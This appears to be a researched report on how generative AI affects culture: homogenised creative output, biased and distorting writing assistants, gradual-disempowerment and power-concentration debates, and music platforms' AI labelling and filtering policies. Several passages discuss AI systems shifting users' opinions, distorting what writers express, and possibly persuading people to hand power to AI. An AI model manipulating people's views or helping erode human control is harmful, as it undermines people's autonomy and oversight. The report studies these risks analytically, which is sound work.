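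The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. Increasing the randomness made the content change more between rounds, but the runs still ended with the same kinds of picture. The researchers also tried 16 combinations of other image generators and describing models, running each 40 times, and again found clusters of similar pictures.

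The twelve motifs are broader than they sound. The clustering method sorts any collection into groups, and some, such as domestic scenes and food, could hold many different pictures. The researchers also told LLaVA to use "vivid, artistic terms", which may have encouraged dramatic lighting. A fifty-word description leaves out most of a picture, so the generator has to fill the gaps with something likely. Similarly, when people retold stories from memory in Frederic Bartlett's classic experiments, the stories drifted towards what the tellers already expected.

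The loop doesn't closely resemble ordinary use, because nobody chose between pictures, corrected a description or stopped when the result became dull. The models learned nothing during the runs, so the study didn't test what happens when AI trains on its own output, though Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) presents it as a partial answer to that question. The loop is more relevant to systems in which models illustrate and describe one another's work with no human involved, though few of those would repeat the process 100 times.

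Image generators can produce repetitive work without any loop. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that the image generator Midjourney responded to quite different prompts with the same few images, such as a woman with a bird in place of a hat. This happened when prompts were ambiguous or the model didn't recognise them. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) shows that the newer GPT-Image-2 kept drawing rings and hearts for "marriage" and open arms or released birds for "freedom". Other models drew different things, so using several models may preserve some variety.

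### Better works that are more alike

People usually edit or reject what AI gives them, so experiments with human users are more informative than closed-loop ones. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative, but the stories were more similar to one another. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports the same trade-off in vibe coding, where people make software by telling an AI what they want.

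Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied how variety changes as more people use AI. Participants wrote very short stories or proposed explanations for strange events, such as stars disappearing one by one. The researchers collected 50 answers for each task and each way of working with AI, then mixed the answers to simulate different rates of AI use. They measured variety as the average difference between two answers picked at random:

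variety = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

Here x is the share of people using AI. H is the average difference between two works made without AI, A is the average difference between two works made with it, and M is the average difference between one of each. Suppose H is 0.6 and A is 0.4.

| Share using AI | Variety if M = 0.6 | Variety if M = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
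| 50% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If AI-assisted works differ a lot from human ones, the first people to use AI increase variety, even though their works resemble one another. Most of the loss comes later, so measurements taken while only half of creators use AI could look reassuring even if variety is about to fall steeply.

In the experiment, quality generally rose and variety fell as more people used AI. Both changes were largest when people copied the AI's answer. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the answers, the explanations were more varied than without AI and the stories were slightly less varied. Using five models with many different personas instead of a single model also preserved more variety in most cases.

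Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about who should supply the ideas. They asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors and explain them. The metaphors became more alike when AI suggested them, but stayed about as varied as without AI when people thought of their own and AI only helped with the explanations.

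The two studies probably got different results because they compared different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared complete answers, so the AI's style affected the result. Dong and Yakura's main result compares only the metaphors. When they included the explanations, AI help made the texts more alike even when people had come up with the metaphors themselves. The variety of ideas seems to depend on who supplies them, and the variety of style on who writes the final text.

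Replacing people with AI reduced variety more than giving them AI help did. Dong and Yakura had language models imitate every participant, using details such as age, education and first language. The most varied imitation, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, was only 75.3% as varied as the work of people who didn't use AI. Making the models' output more random increased variety up to a limit. Only one setting exceeded that limit, and about a seventh of the words it produced were gibberish.

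### Rewards for originality

People in these experiments had little reason to stand out, whereas a novelist or a band usually has one. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether that incentive matters. In one experiment 200 people wrote short stories, and in another 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 Mini freely. Some participants competed for bonuses for originality, and others earned them for technical quality.

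The AI's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted, on measures that compare meaning and style. People's choices and edits thus restored much of the variety. But the submitted texts were still more alike than those written without AI in 19 of 28 comparisons. Among people using AI, the originality bonus made the pitches more varied on six of seven measures but had no clear effect on the stories. The bonus did not bring variety back to the level of people working without AI in either experiment.

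Creative markets may therefore lose less variety than experiments that don't reward originality suggest, at least where audiences want something new. In self-published genre fiction, even the top-earning novels without AI text relied heavily on familiar phrases, so the reward for originality may be weak there. Jo and Raghavan also found that people with more AI experience kept more of its text. If experience causes this, works could become more alike as people get used to the tools.

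### When AI adds variety

Two experiments found that AI made a collection of works more varied. In one, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024), more than 800 people from over 40 countries looked at example ideas before offering their own. Seeing many ChatGPT ideas among the examples made people's ideas more varied but didn't make individual ideas more creative.

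Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, asked people and GPT-4o to rewrite stories over 25 rounds. Participants were placed in five-by-five grids of only people, only AI or a mix of both, and each chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. Every grid began with the same story about a man named John, his lost key and his cat. The AI-only stories were the most varied at first, but they became more alike, with more of them about space and dreams. The mixed grid's stories became more varied and ended up the most varied. People in the human-only grid kept writing about John, the key and the cat.

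These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. In both experiments, the alternative to AI's ideas was other participants' ideas, which also make people's work more alike. In the studies that found less variety, people without AI worked alone. Real writers read other writers, so comparisons with isolated people probably exaggerate the loss of variety.

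The story experiment is weak evidence by itself, though. Its human-only condition had 625 people who each contributed once, exactly enough to fill one grid for 25 rounds. There seems to have been only one grid of each kind, and the Music Lab experiment showed that identical groups can develop very differently. Starting every grid with the same story also favoured GPT-4o, because it abandoned the original plot more readily.

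Evidence from markets is no clearer. One version of the study of stock images reported more variety, while another reported a heavy concentration of AI images. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Yiyong Zhou and colleagues in which people's work remained more alike after they lost access to AI. If this happens widely, variety would not return as soon as people stopped using AI.

### Why people might choose what slows their group down

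People have a reason to use AI if it improves their own work, even if their combined use makes culture less inventive. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) model this conflict in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. In their model, a complement user asks AI for suggestions but does most of the work, while a substitute user gives AI a brief instruction and leaves most of the work to it.

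The model extends Joseph Henrich's 2004 theory of how skills accumulate over generations. Each person tries to learn from the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but a few do better, and the next generation learns from them. α is how far a typical learner falls short, and β is how widely learners' results vary. AI reduces both, and it reduces them more when people use it as a substitute than as a complement.

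The model uses a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its standard properties give these averages, relative to the skill of the person everyone copied:

average learner = −α + 0.58β

best of N learners = −α + β × (0.58 + ln N)

Suppose 1,000 people learn, and α = 5 and β = 1 before anyone uses AI. The reductions below come from Zhong and colleagues' main comparison.

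| Use of AI | α | β | Average learner | Best of 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | 4 | 0.95 | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

People who use AI as a substitute do best on average, but a group of them improves most slowly because its best learner gains least. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, the substitute group was ahead at first, but the group that used AI as a complement overtook it after 18 generations.

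People in the model also copy the AI habits of more skilled people. In a single mixed population, everyone can learn from the same top person, so substitute users benefit from discoveries they rarely make themselves. Because they look more skilled on average, others copy them, substitution takes over, and progress slows for everyone.

Boundaries between groups can reverse this. Suppose people learn skills only within their own group and mostly copy the AI habits of its members. The complement group then keeps its discoveries and eventually pulls ahead, and outsiders who meet its members start to copy how they use AI. Biologists and anthropologists call this kind of competition group selection. In one simulation with three groups, complementary use spread to everyone when people made 85% of their contacts within their own group. In 100 further runs with other settings, it reliably prevailed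 only when that figure was above about 90%. With weaker boundaries, substitution spread into the complement group before that group's long-term advantage could build up.

All of this depends on how much substitution reduces variety. In the example above, if substitution reduced β by only 20%, the best learner would gain 3.5, so substitution would be better for the group as well. The experiments on stories and metaphors don't give a value for β, because they measure how much works differ from one another, not how much skill varies. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support.

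A single scale of skill also suits boat-building better than fiction, since a new novel doesn't have to surpass older ones to be worth reading. The model also leaves out AI that makes its own discoveries, as AlphaGo did. The advice to preserve boundaries and use a variety of AI models is still reasonable, because both would also reduce uniformity for simpler reasons. Writers in many countries now use the same few chatbots, so they are closer to the mixed population in which substitution prevails.

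### How writing assistants change opinions

AI could also change what people believe, even if the works they make remained varied. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

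Some of the same researchers repeated the test with other issues. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people who received biased autocomplete suggestions. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by about half a point on average on a scale from 1 to 5, even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

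Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased AI suggestions changed people's opinions despite warnings about the bias, and changed them more than ready-made arguments did. A likely reason is that people treat what they have helped to write as their own view. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with AI spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more effort judging and developing the AI's.

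It is unclear how long the shifts last. Both studies asked for people's opinions after the writing task, and AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports plans to investigate how long the effects found in the first study last. A half-point shift that fades overnight would matter much less than one that builds up over years of daily use.

The researchers chose the bias in these experiments, so the results show that whoever controls a popular assistant could change people's opinions, but not that ordinary assistants do so. If rival assistants leaned in opposite directions, some of their effects on public opinion might cancel out.

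Ordinary assistants may still favour some cultures over others. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports that AI suggestions made writing more Western in style. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that models poorly represent communities with little training data, so people from those communities could lose some of what makes their writing distinctive when they edit it with AI. Dong and Yakura's results fit this concern. Non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers when working without AI, but there was no clear difference between the groups when AI supplied ideas, although the change in the gap could be due to chance. However, a change in style or imagery is not necessarily a change in values, since a person can use Western phrasing to defend a local custom.

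### Opinions that nobody meant to express

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots without giving them a political bias. In the main study, 1,501 adults in the UK wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the person's rating of the proposal, their notes or their full text. Participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

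More than 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On scales from 0 to 100, AI made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic, but 3.7 points less angry. It also made them seem richer, better educated and much more likely to be native English speakers. With AI, writers seemed more alike on 22 of 29 measures. The three chatbots changed readers' impressions in similar ways, so switching between them would have made little difference.

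This is the best evidence here of a change nobody chose. Nobody told the chatbots to make people sound more extreme, and most participants disliked the idea. Yet warning people about it didn't make them edit more or choose the AI's version less often. Telling the chatbot to preserve the writer's position didn't clearly help either.

The study measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers' own values changed, and 4.5 points is a small difference. But readers may respond to the position a text expresses, whatever the writer thinks. In a further test, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found AI writing more persuasive, when the AI had distorted the writing more.

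The researchers reduced the distortions that writers disliked by training models to score drafts and using the scores to steer the chatbots' output. But writers then became less willing to accept the text. A company competing for users would therefore have a reason to leave the distortions in, even if neither the company nor its users wanted public debate to become more extreme.

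## Whether displaced creators mean disempowered people

Changes in who makes culture, or in what it contains, don't prove that people have lost influence over it. For example, a company may leave distortions in its chatbot's writing that users never wanted, but those users can still complain or switch to a rival. Bales makes a similar point in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, arguing that even if AI systems seized a great deal of power, it would take a further argument to show that people had lost theirs.

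Whether people lose influence when AI displaces human creators depends on what influence means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. By that standard, a society could watch AI-made films every night and still be in control, as long as it could change course. A society could also have little control despite employing thousands of novelists, if they all wrote what a ministry told them to.

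### Audiences still choose

The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that even if AI produces most of what people read and watch, producers will have to please human audiences as long as people still have most of the money. He also expects harmful influences to weaken over time, because people hooked on bad entertainment will visibly do worse and lose status, while others copy those who are flourishing. AI producers, unlike human ones, would not be ruined by a culture that favoured human extinction, but they would struggle to find customers for it.

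Jan Kulveit, the lead author of the original argument, replied that economists usually take people's preferences as given, whereas culture largely creates them. Whoever makes most of the culture therefore influences what people, including the rich, will want next. He gave the example of people in India and Pakistan who earn a little income by running anonymous accounts that influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter. He thinks they influence even Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that Musk has remained exceptionally productive, and that people would not copy a habit that ruined him.

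The two men are talking about different kinds of loss. A person can keep the same goals but lose the power to achieve them, or keep the power while the goals change. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models the first kind in people who rely on an AI adviser, and leaves the second for future work. It values everything by the person's original goals:

loss = what the person could achieve without the adviser − what the person can expect to achieve with it

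Consumer choice protects well against the first kind of loss, since people can stop paying for what they dislike, but it does little against the second. Changes in taste are hard to judge by people's original goals, though, because by that standard someone who learned to love opera would seem to have lost something. A fairer test is whether people would approve of the change if they knew how it came about.

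What people click on can also differ from what they would choose on reflection. Suppose a reader spends 90 minutes an evening on AI-written serials and 30 minutes on a novel, but wishes it were the other way round. A service that ranks by time spent would give the serials three times the weight. Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible result, in which people keep creating but works that support human welfare gradually disappear from view because they rank badly, not because anyone suppresses them. The paper includes no measurements. Services could avoid some of the problem by relying more on what people deliberately buy or subscribe to.

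Davidson also points out that people will own the AI systems that make culture. One of Kulveit's co-authors asked why, in that case, people already produce clickbait. The owners may be shareholders in companies that compete for clicks, and none of them needs to like the result. Audiences keep influence over what they can recognise and avoid, such as a dull book, but they have much less over slow changes in their own tastes.

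### How much a short prompt decides

A person asked for nearly every AI-made work, and often picked the best of several versions. Perhaps authorship has only moved to that person, as it moved to film directors when they took credit for work that depends on actors, editors and camera crews.

A 20-word prompt for an 80,000-word novel is 0.025% of the novel's length. Picking the best of 50 drafts adds about as much information as answering five or six yes-or-no questions. Some decisions matter far more than others, and an instruction like "make the detective the murderer" changes the whole book. But a short prompt still leaves the model to fill in how the characters talk, what counts as funny and who ends up happy.

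Patrons who commissioned paintings also gave short instructions, but a thousand patrons hired many different painters, while a thousand people with similar ideas may now use the same model. If the model fills in what their instructions leave out in the same way each time, those people control how their works differ, and the model's makers influence what the works have in common, often without meaning to. GPT-Image-2's tendency to draw rings and hearts for "marriage" is a small example. A novelist who argues with a chatbot for months and rewrites every page leaves far less for the model to fill in.

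Relying on AI need not be disempowering. *Who's in Charge?* treats deference to an AI assistant as a problem only if it has certain effects, such as giving people a distorted view of reality or value judgements that aren't really their own. Asking an AI for a picture for a village newsletter is unlikely to have such effects, but publishing a political paragraph that makes the writer sound more extreme than she is might. Participants in Röttger and colleagues' study usually left such paragraphs unedited.

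### Photography, recorded music and AI

Photography took much of the portrait trade from painters, and sound films put cinema musicians out of work, but people kept shaping culture. Sahoo argues that AI is different because earlier technologies amplified or redirected human participation, while AI could replace it entirely. To do that, AI would have to take over every role in culture, and so far it has taken over some much more than others.

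| Role | After photography and recording | With AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Making the work | People using machines | AI alone for many books, songs and pictures |
| Deciding what to promote | Editors, disc jockeys and shop owners | Mostly software on large platforms, under rules that people set |
| Discussing it and passing it on | People | Mostly people, with some chatbots |
| Enjoying it and paying for it | People | People, though AI agents can shop for them |

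AI differs from a camera in the first two rows, but it doesn't yet fill every role. The last two rows matter because works that pass through human minds change to fit them. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes experiments in which large groups of people invented categories for unfamiliar things. Even weak shared biases drew the groups towards similar categories. As long as people remember and retell stories, human minds will keep filtering culture this way, even if an AI wrote the first version. Stories that circulated mainly among AI systems would bypass that filter.

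### Few people ever had a large audience

Most human creators had little influence to lose, since their work reached very few people. Cheap AI tools might even spread influence more widely by letting more people take part in making culture.

Suppose 100,000 people write one song each and the public remembers 1,000 of them. If AI tools bring in another 900,000 songwriters and the public still remembers only 1,000 songs, ten times as many people take part, but each songwriter's chance of having written a remembered song falls from 1% to 0.1%. The successful songwriters could still become a more representative group if the tools helped people who could never afford a studio, or who write in a language that record labels ignore. Sales and streaming figures don't show whether this is happening. A song can also matter to the writer's family and friends even if nobody else hears it.

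But successful creators can influence people far more powerful than themselves. A commenter on Davidson's essay recalls that Louis XVI's court read Voltaire even though he was hostile to it, because few people were as witty. Some aristocrats came to agree with writers like him and gave up power they could have kept. The commenter worries that AI writers could similarly persuade people to hand power to AI.

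But the commenter also hopes that if good writing becomes cheap, groups that defend human interests might fund only 1% of AI-written content and still match the rest for quality. Readers who preferred their message could then choose it. They would have to find it first, though, and a platform that divided exposure by volume would show it only 1% of the time. If witty writing had been cheap in Voltaire's time, the court could also have replaced him with an equally funny flatterer. People in power would then have less reason to read anyone who disagreed with them.

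### When the winners are also people

AI companies and platforms have human owners, so creators may be losing influence to other people rather than to machines. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, an essay by a member of the group EuroSafeAI, uses the sociologist Michael Mann's four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political. If AI replaces workers, income shifts from them to the far smaller number of people who own capital, who can use it to buy the other kinds of power. The author suspects that demand for human-made work will protect human creators for now. One reason to doubt this is that customers paid no more for computer games by human designers, though they knew almost nothing about the designers.

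Davidson also expects power to become concentrated. If AI systems do what their owners want, he sees no reason why the few dozen people who run the leading companies and states would compete so fiercely that they lost power themselves. He guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of aligning AI, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

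Kulveit doubts that people at the top have as much control as they seem to. He says the head of a large organisation is often more its servant than its master. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how it does so. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told an interviewer that the English aristocracy owned all the land before the Industrial Revolution and still missed most of the wealth that followed.

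These examples support the argument less than they seem to. Kings did not lose their power through a quiet drift. The commenter who mentioned Voltaire points out that Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and that later British kings gave up their remaining powers partly to avoid the same fate. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the original argument, adds that people don't generally regard the aristocracy's decline as bad. And the power kings and aristocrats lost went to other people, so their history doesn't show that everyone can lose power at once.

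One test of whether owners are in control is whether they could change course and stay in business. Deezer, Spotify and TIDAL have each restricted AI music in some way, which suggests that identifiable people are still in charge. But these decisions put little business at risk, because AI tracks get so little genuine listening. If such tracks ever made up half of all listening, a service that dropped them might lose its subscribers to a rival, and its owners would be much less free to restrict them.

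Owners may also influence culture without being able to steer it. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that as AI models describe a culture more precisely, they become worse at forecasting how it will change, because the models now take part in that culture. If so, a company could change the habits of millions of people without being able to predict how.

If a few owners hold the power, governments can break up their companies, require outside audits or insist that several people approve important decisions. If competition pushes every owner in the same direction, replacing them would achieve little, because their successors would face the same pressure. Governments would instead need rules that bind all competitors, including foreign ones. Rose Hadshar wrote a profile of power concentration for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and her post announcing it lists the relative importance of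 deliberate power grabs and gradual disempowerment as something she wishes people understood better.

Whether creators lose influence to AI or to the people who own it may not matter much to those who have no power in either case. A novelist who loses her readers to an AI company is no better off if a person owns that company. *Human empowerment in an AI society* counts domination by other people as one kind of disempowerment, alongside humanity's loss of its ability to steer.

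### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' argument and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both contain feedback loops, but Jedlička complains that these only ever make matters worse. He thinks the scenarios leave out the social mechanisms that could slow, divert or reverse the process.

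People respond to how they interpret a technology as well as to what it does. Groups that lose from AI can organise against it, while those whose jobs depend on it can organise to defend it. People may also reject AI because they feel it limits their freedom. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy would lead to different results from the looser American approach. He therefore expects many possible paths rather than a single worldwide decline into disempowerment.

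His example closest to culture is the Writers Guild of America, whose members went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He notes that the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier protesters. One earlier group, the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–1812, had little lasting effect.

This is a strong objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it gives less reason to expect that resistance would succeed. A strike hurts a studio only if the studio needs writers, and AI could end that need. Audiences may also not notice a gradual change in what they enjoy, as writers notice losing work. Jedlička accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He leaves the question of when each mechanism would decide the outcome to future research.

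The argument also assumes that societies start in reasonable shape. The first claim in 80,000 Hours' profile of gradual disempowerment is that economies and governments roughly serve people's interests. The organisation concedes that these systems also produce wars and pollution, but points to longer lives and greater wealth. Critics of this premise cite a 2014 study of 1,779 American policy questions by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost.

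If ordinary people already have little influence, they have less to lose to AI, but the institutions that should correct the problem are also weaker. A fair estimate of the loss in culture uses the media before generative AI as its baseline, when large companies already decided much of what people saw and heard. Comparison with a culture in which everyone had an equal say would exaggerate the loss.

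### What would make the loss hard to reverse

People can hand work to AI and still keep control of it. Davidson argues that not letting AI systems make decisions could be a grave mistake if they are more competent than people and share their aims. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), delegation leads to permanent disempowerment only if people lose both meaningful influence over the future and every realistic way of getting it back. People who can still overrule a system, replace it or change the rules that govern it have not reached that point.

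Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. That is reassuring only if responding doesn't become harder in the meantime.

Displacing creators might disempower people partly because skills could be lost. Suppose novelists have 40-year careers, with equal numbers at each stage, and no new novelists start. After ten years, a quarter would have retired, and the rest could still teach. After 30 years, only a quarter would be left, and after 40 years there would be none. In Sahoo's scenario, people delegate work because they are less efficient than AI, lose their abilities through lack of practice, and then can't take the work back. But books and recordings would survive, and AI tutors could help people relearn. New illustrators were also still joining Pixiv six months after AI images began to flood it.

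Dependence could be harder to undo, especially if people become attached to the AI systems themselves. Jedlička describes a study in which children bonded within days with home robots that couldn't speak, and used them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Someone who reads AI-written stories because they are cheap can go back to human ones more easily than someone whose favourite AI character talks to her every evening.

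Past spending and established routines also make it hard for businesses to change course. A publisher that has dismissed its editors and planned its year around forty AI-written novels a month can't quickly return to five human-written ones. Competition makes this worse. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects some people to accept bargains such as a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over afterward. Others might then have to accept similar terms to keep up, even if they cared more about the long run.

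Captured institutions would be the hardest to recover from, because people need working institutions to fix everything else. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove safeguards that others put in place. Replacing creators' lost income with public money could make this danger worse. As one of Kulveit's co-authors points out, people who lose their savings can still live on wages, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. An artist with a paying audience can likewise survive losing a grant. If AI had taken most of that audience and the state paid for nearly all human-made art, the government could silence artists who criticized it by cutting their funding.

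## Labels, filters and exclusion from recommendations

To protect human creators without public money, platforms can label AI-made works, let people filter them out, stop recommending them or ban them. A label or filter works only if it changes what audiences choose. Exclusion from recommendations acts later, by stopping AI works from turning a small early lead into a large one. Music services have gone furthest, starting with Deezer.

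### Deezer's measures

Deezer began detecting fully AI-generated tracks in January 2025 and then stopped recommending them, partly as an experiment. According to Michigan Public (2025), staff wanted to know how many people would play such songs without a recommendation, and whether the songs were a new niche genre or appealed to younger listeners. They found no sign of either trend, and about 70% of the streams were fraudulent.

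Deezer began labelling AI music in June 2025. By August 2026, it had excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations, and Wendel reports that Deezer has labelled over 14 million albums. In July 2026, Deezer announced in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that it would also delete AI tracks used for streaming fraud and any AI tracks that nobody had played for six months.

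AI tracks still turn up in searches, so Deezer is adding a switch that removes them. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said in mid-November that the switch would arrive in December, Terroy reports. There was no news of a launch by December 5.

Deezer attributes AI tracks' small share of streams to their exclusion from recommendations, but their share is similarly small on Apple Music. Deezer also has no comparison group, because it excluded every AI track it detected.

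Deleting every AI track from Deezer would protect the royalty pool from at most about a third of streaming fraud, because the rest involves other music. Deezer found that 8% of its streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI tracks had 3% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, they accounted for about a third of the fraud. If they had 1% of streams, with the same share fraudulent, they accounted for about a tenth.

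Deleting unplayed tracks saves no royalties, but it makes searches less cluttered. Deezer has not extended the rule to human-made music, much of which also has almost no listeners.

### What other platforms do

Spotify's main rule is about who the artist appears to be. In August 2026, it announced an "AI Persona" badge for profiles whose name and pictures seem to present a realistic but AI-generated person. Artists can declare this themselves, and Spotify's reviewers also look for such profiles, starting with those with larger audiences. Artists can appeal. Listeners can see whether the artist or Spotify applied the badge, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). Spotify may still recommend AI Personas' music to listeners who follow them.

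The badge depends on how the artist is presented, not on how the music was made. Someone who releases a fully AI-generated album under her own name and photograph doesn't get one. A guitarist who uses an AI-generated face could be excluded from recommendations even if he plays every note. A company that mass-produces AI music might avoid the badge by using cartoons as artist pictures.

Spotify has a second filter for low-quality music. *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from recommendations in 2026, using evidence such as how often listeners skipped or reported them. Spotify has also deleted more than 75 million spam tracks, according to *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026). Some of this spam may be human-made, so neither number measures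 how much AI music Spotify has restricted. Judging tracks by skips could also hurt unusual human music that most people skip but a few love.

Apple Music relies on the companies that deliver music to it to tag AI content. The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs* reports that Apple is making these tags mandatory, though it hasn't explained how it will enforce the rule, and that later in 2026 it will show listeners a "Made With AI" label on content "materially generated using AI". That wording leaves a lot of room for judgement about a song with, say, human vocals and an AI-generated backing track.

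YouTube's rules on AI video aim to protect viewers from deception rather than to protect creators. They require creators to disclose realistic AI-generated video. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* reports that YouTube now also adds a label if it detects a significant amount of photorealistic AI content. Animated or clearly unrealistic videos carry a disclosure only in the description, and no label affects recommendations or a creator's eligibility to earn money, according to BusinessDay. A wholly AI-generated cartoon can therefore compete with human animators on equal terms, with a less visible label than a realistic clip.

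Bandcamp, a site where fans buy music directly from artists, has the strictest rule. It bans AI-generated tracks altogether, according to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026).

| Platform | What audiences see | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Labels on albums with fully AI-generated music | No recommendations or chart places for such tracks; deletion of fraudulent and unplayed ones |
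| Spotify | AI Persona badges; voluntary credits for AI use in a song | No recommendations for AI Personas by default; normal royalties |
| Apple Music | "Made With AI" labels, due by the end of 2026 | Mandatory tags; penalties for fraud |
| YouTube | Labels on realistic AI-generated video | None on recommendations or earnings because of a label |
| Bandcamp | No labels needed if the ban works | A ban on AI-generated tracks |
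| Amazon ebooks | Nothing, although authors must tell Amazon about AI-generated content | Two new titles per format a week |

Amazon's weekly cap is the only measure in the table aimed directly at the number of new works. It applies to human authors too, but hardly any of them write two books a week.

Charts matter because people are drawn to works that look popular, as they were in the Music Lab experiment. Wendel reports that 60% of respondents in the 2026 Ipsos survey wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of the major charts. The music magazine *Billboard* already uses Deezer's detector to identify AI tracks in its charts. Removing such tracks would deny them free publicity but make the charts a less accurate record of what people play and buy.

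### What the law requires

The transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026, as PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI Persona artists from recommendations in mid September* (2026) notes. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a way that software can detect. In 2025, the European Commission proposed giving tools already on the market extra time to comply.

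The Act requires visible disclosure in far fewer cases. Businesses must disclose deepfakes, which are AI-generated pictures, recordings or videos that could pass for real people, places or events. If the work is obviously artistic or fictional, they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil it for the audience. They must disclose AI-written text only if it informs the public about matters of public interest, and not if someone has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. An AI-written romance novel therefore needs no visible label, and a song by an invented singer probably doesn't either.

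Platforms could still use the hidden marks to identify AI-generated work instead of guessing from the sound of a track or the style of a text. But a mark stored in a file is lost when someone copies a chatbot's answer into a new document, and people who run a model on their own computers may be able to turn the marking off. China's rules, in force since September 2025, go further and require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content as well as hidden marks.

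### Works that are partly AI-made

Deezer's new filter will not cover AI-assisted tracks, which Lanternier told Reuters are harder to detect. Spotify's Sam Duboff describes the line between AI music and other music as increasingly unclear in TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026).

In France, 90% of those surveyed wanted labels on AI-assisted music, and 88% wanted them on fully AI-generated music. Services can't meet this demand without relying on what musicians tell them, and musicians have a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose a singer would lose 20% of her plays if her song were labeled, and 60% if the service caught her hiding her use of AI. She would keep more plays on average by hiding it unless the chance of getting caught was above one in three. For a song with a few AI-generated harmonies, the chance is probably much lower, so the labels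 would go mostly to musicians who were honest about using AI.

A broad definition causes a different problem. If a singer had to declare that software helped clean up her recording, the label might eventually cover most new music, and listeners could no longer use it to find songs that people wrote and performed.

Measures that focus on fully AI-generated works also leave much of the possible harm to culture unaddressed. In the experiments where works became more alike or writers' opinions shifted, the writers were people using AI assistants, and almost every filter described here would let such text through. Exclusion may protect musicians' income and visibility, but it does not stop millions of people from accepting the same few chatbots' suggestions.

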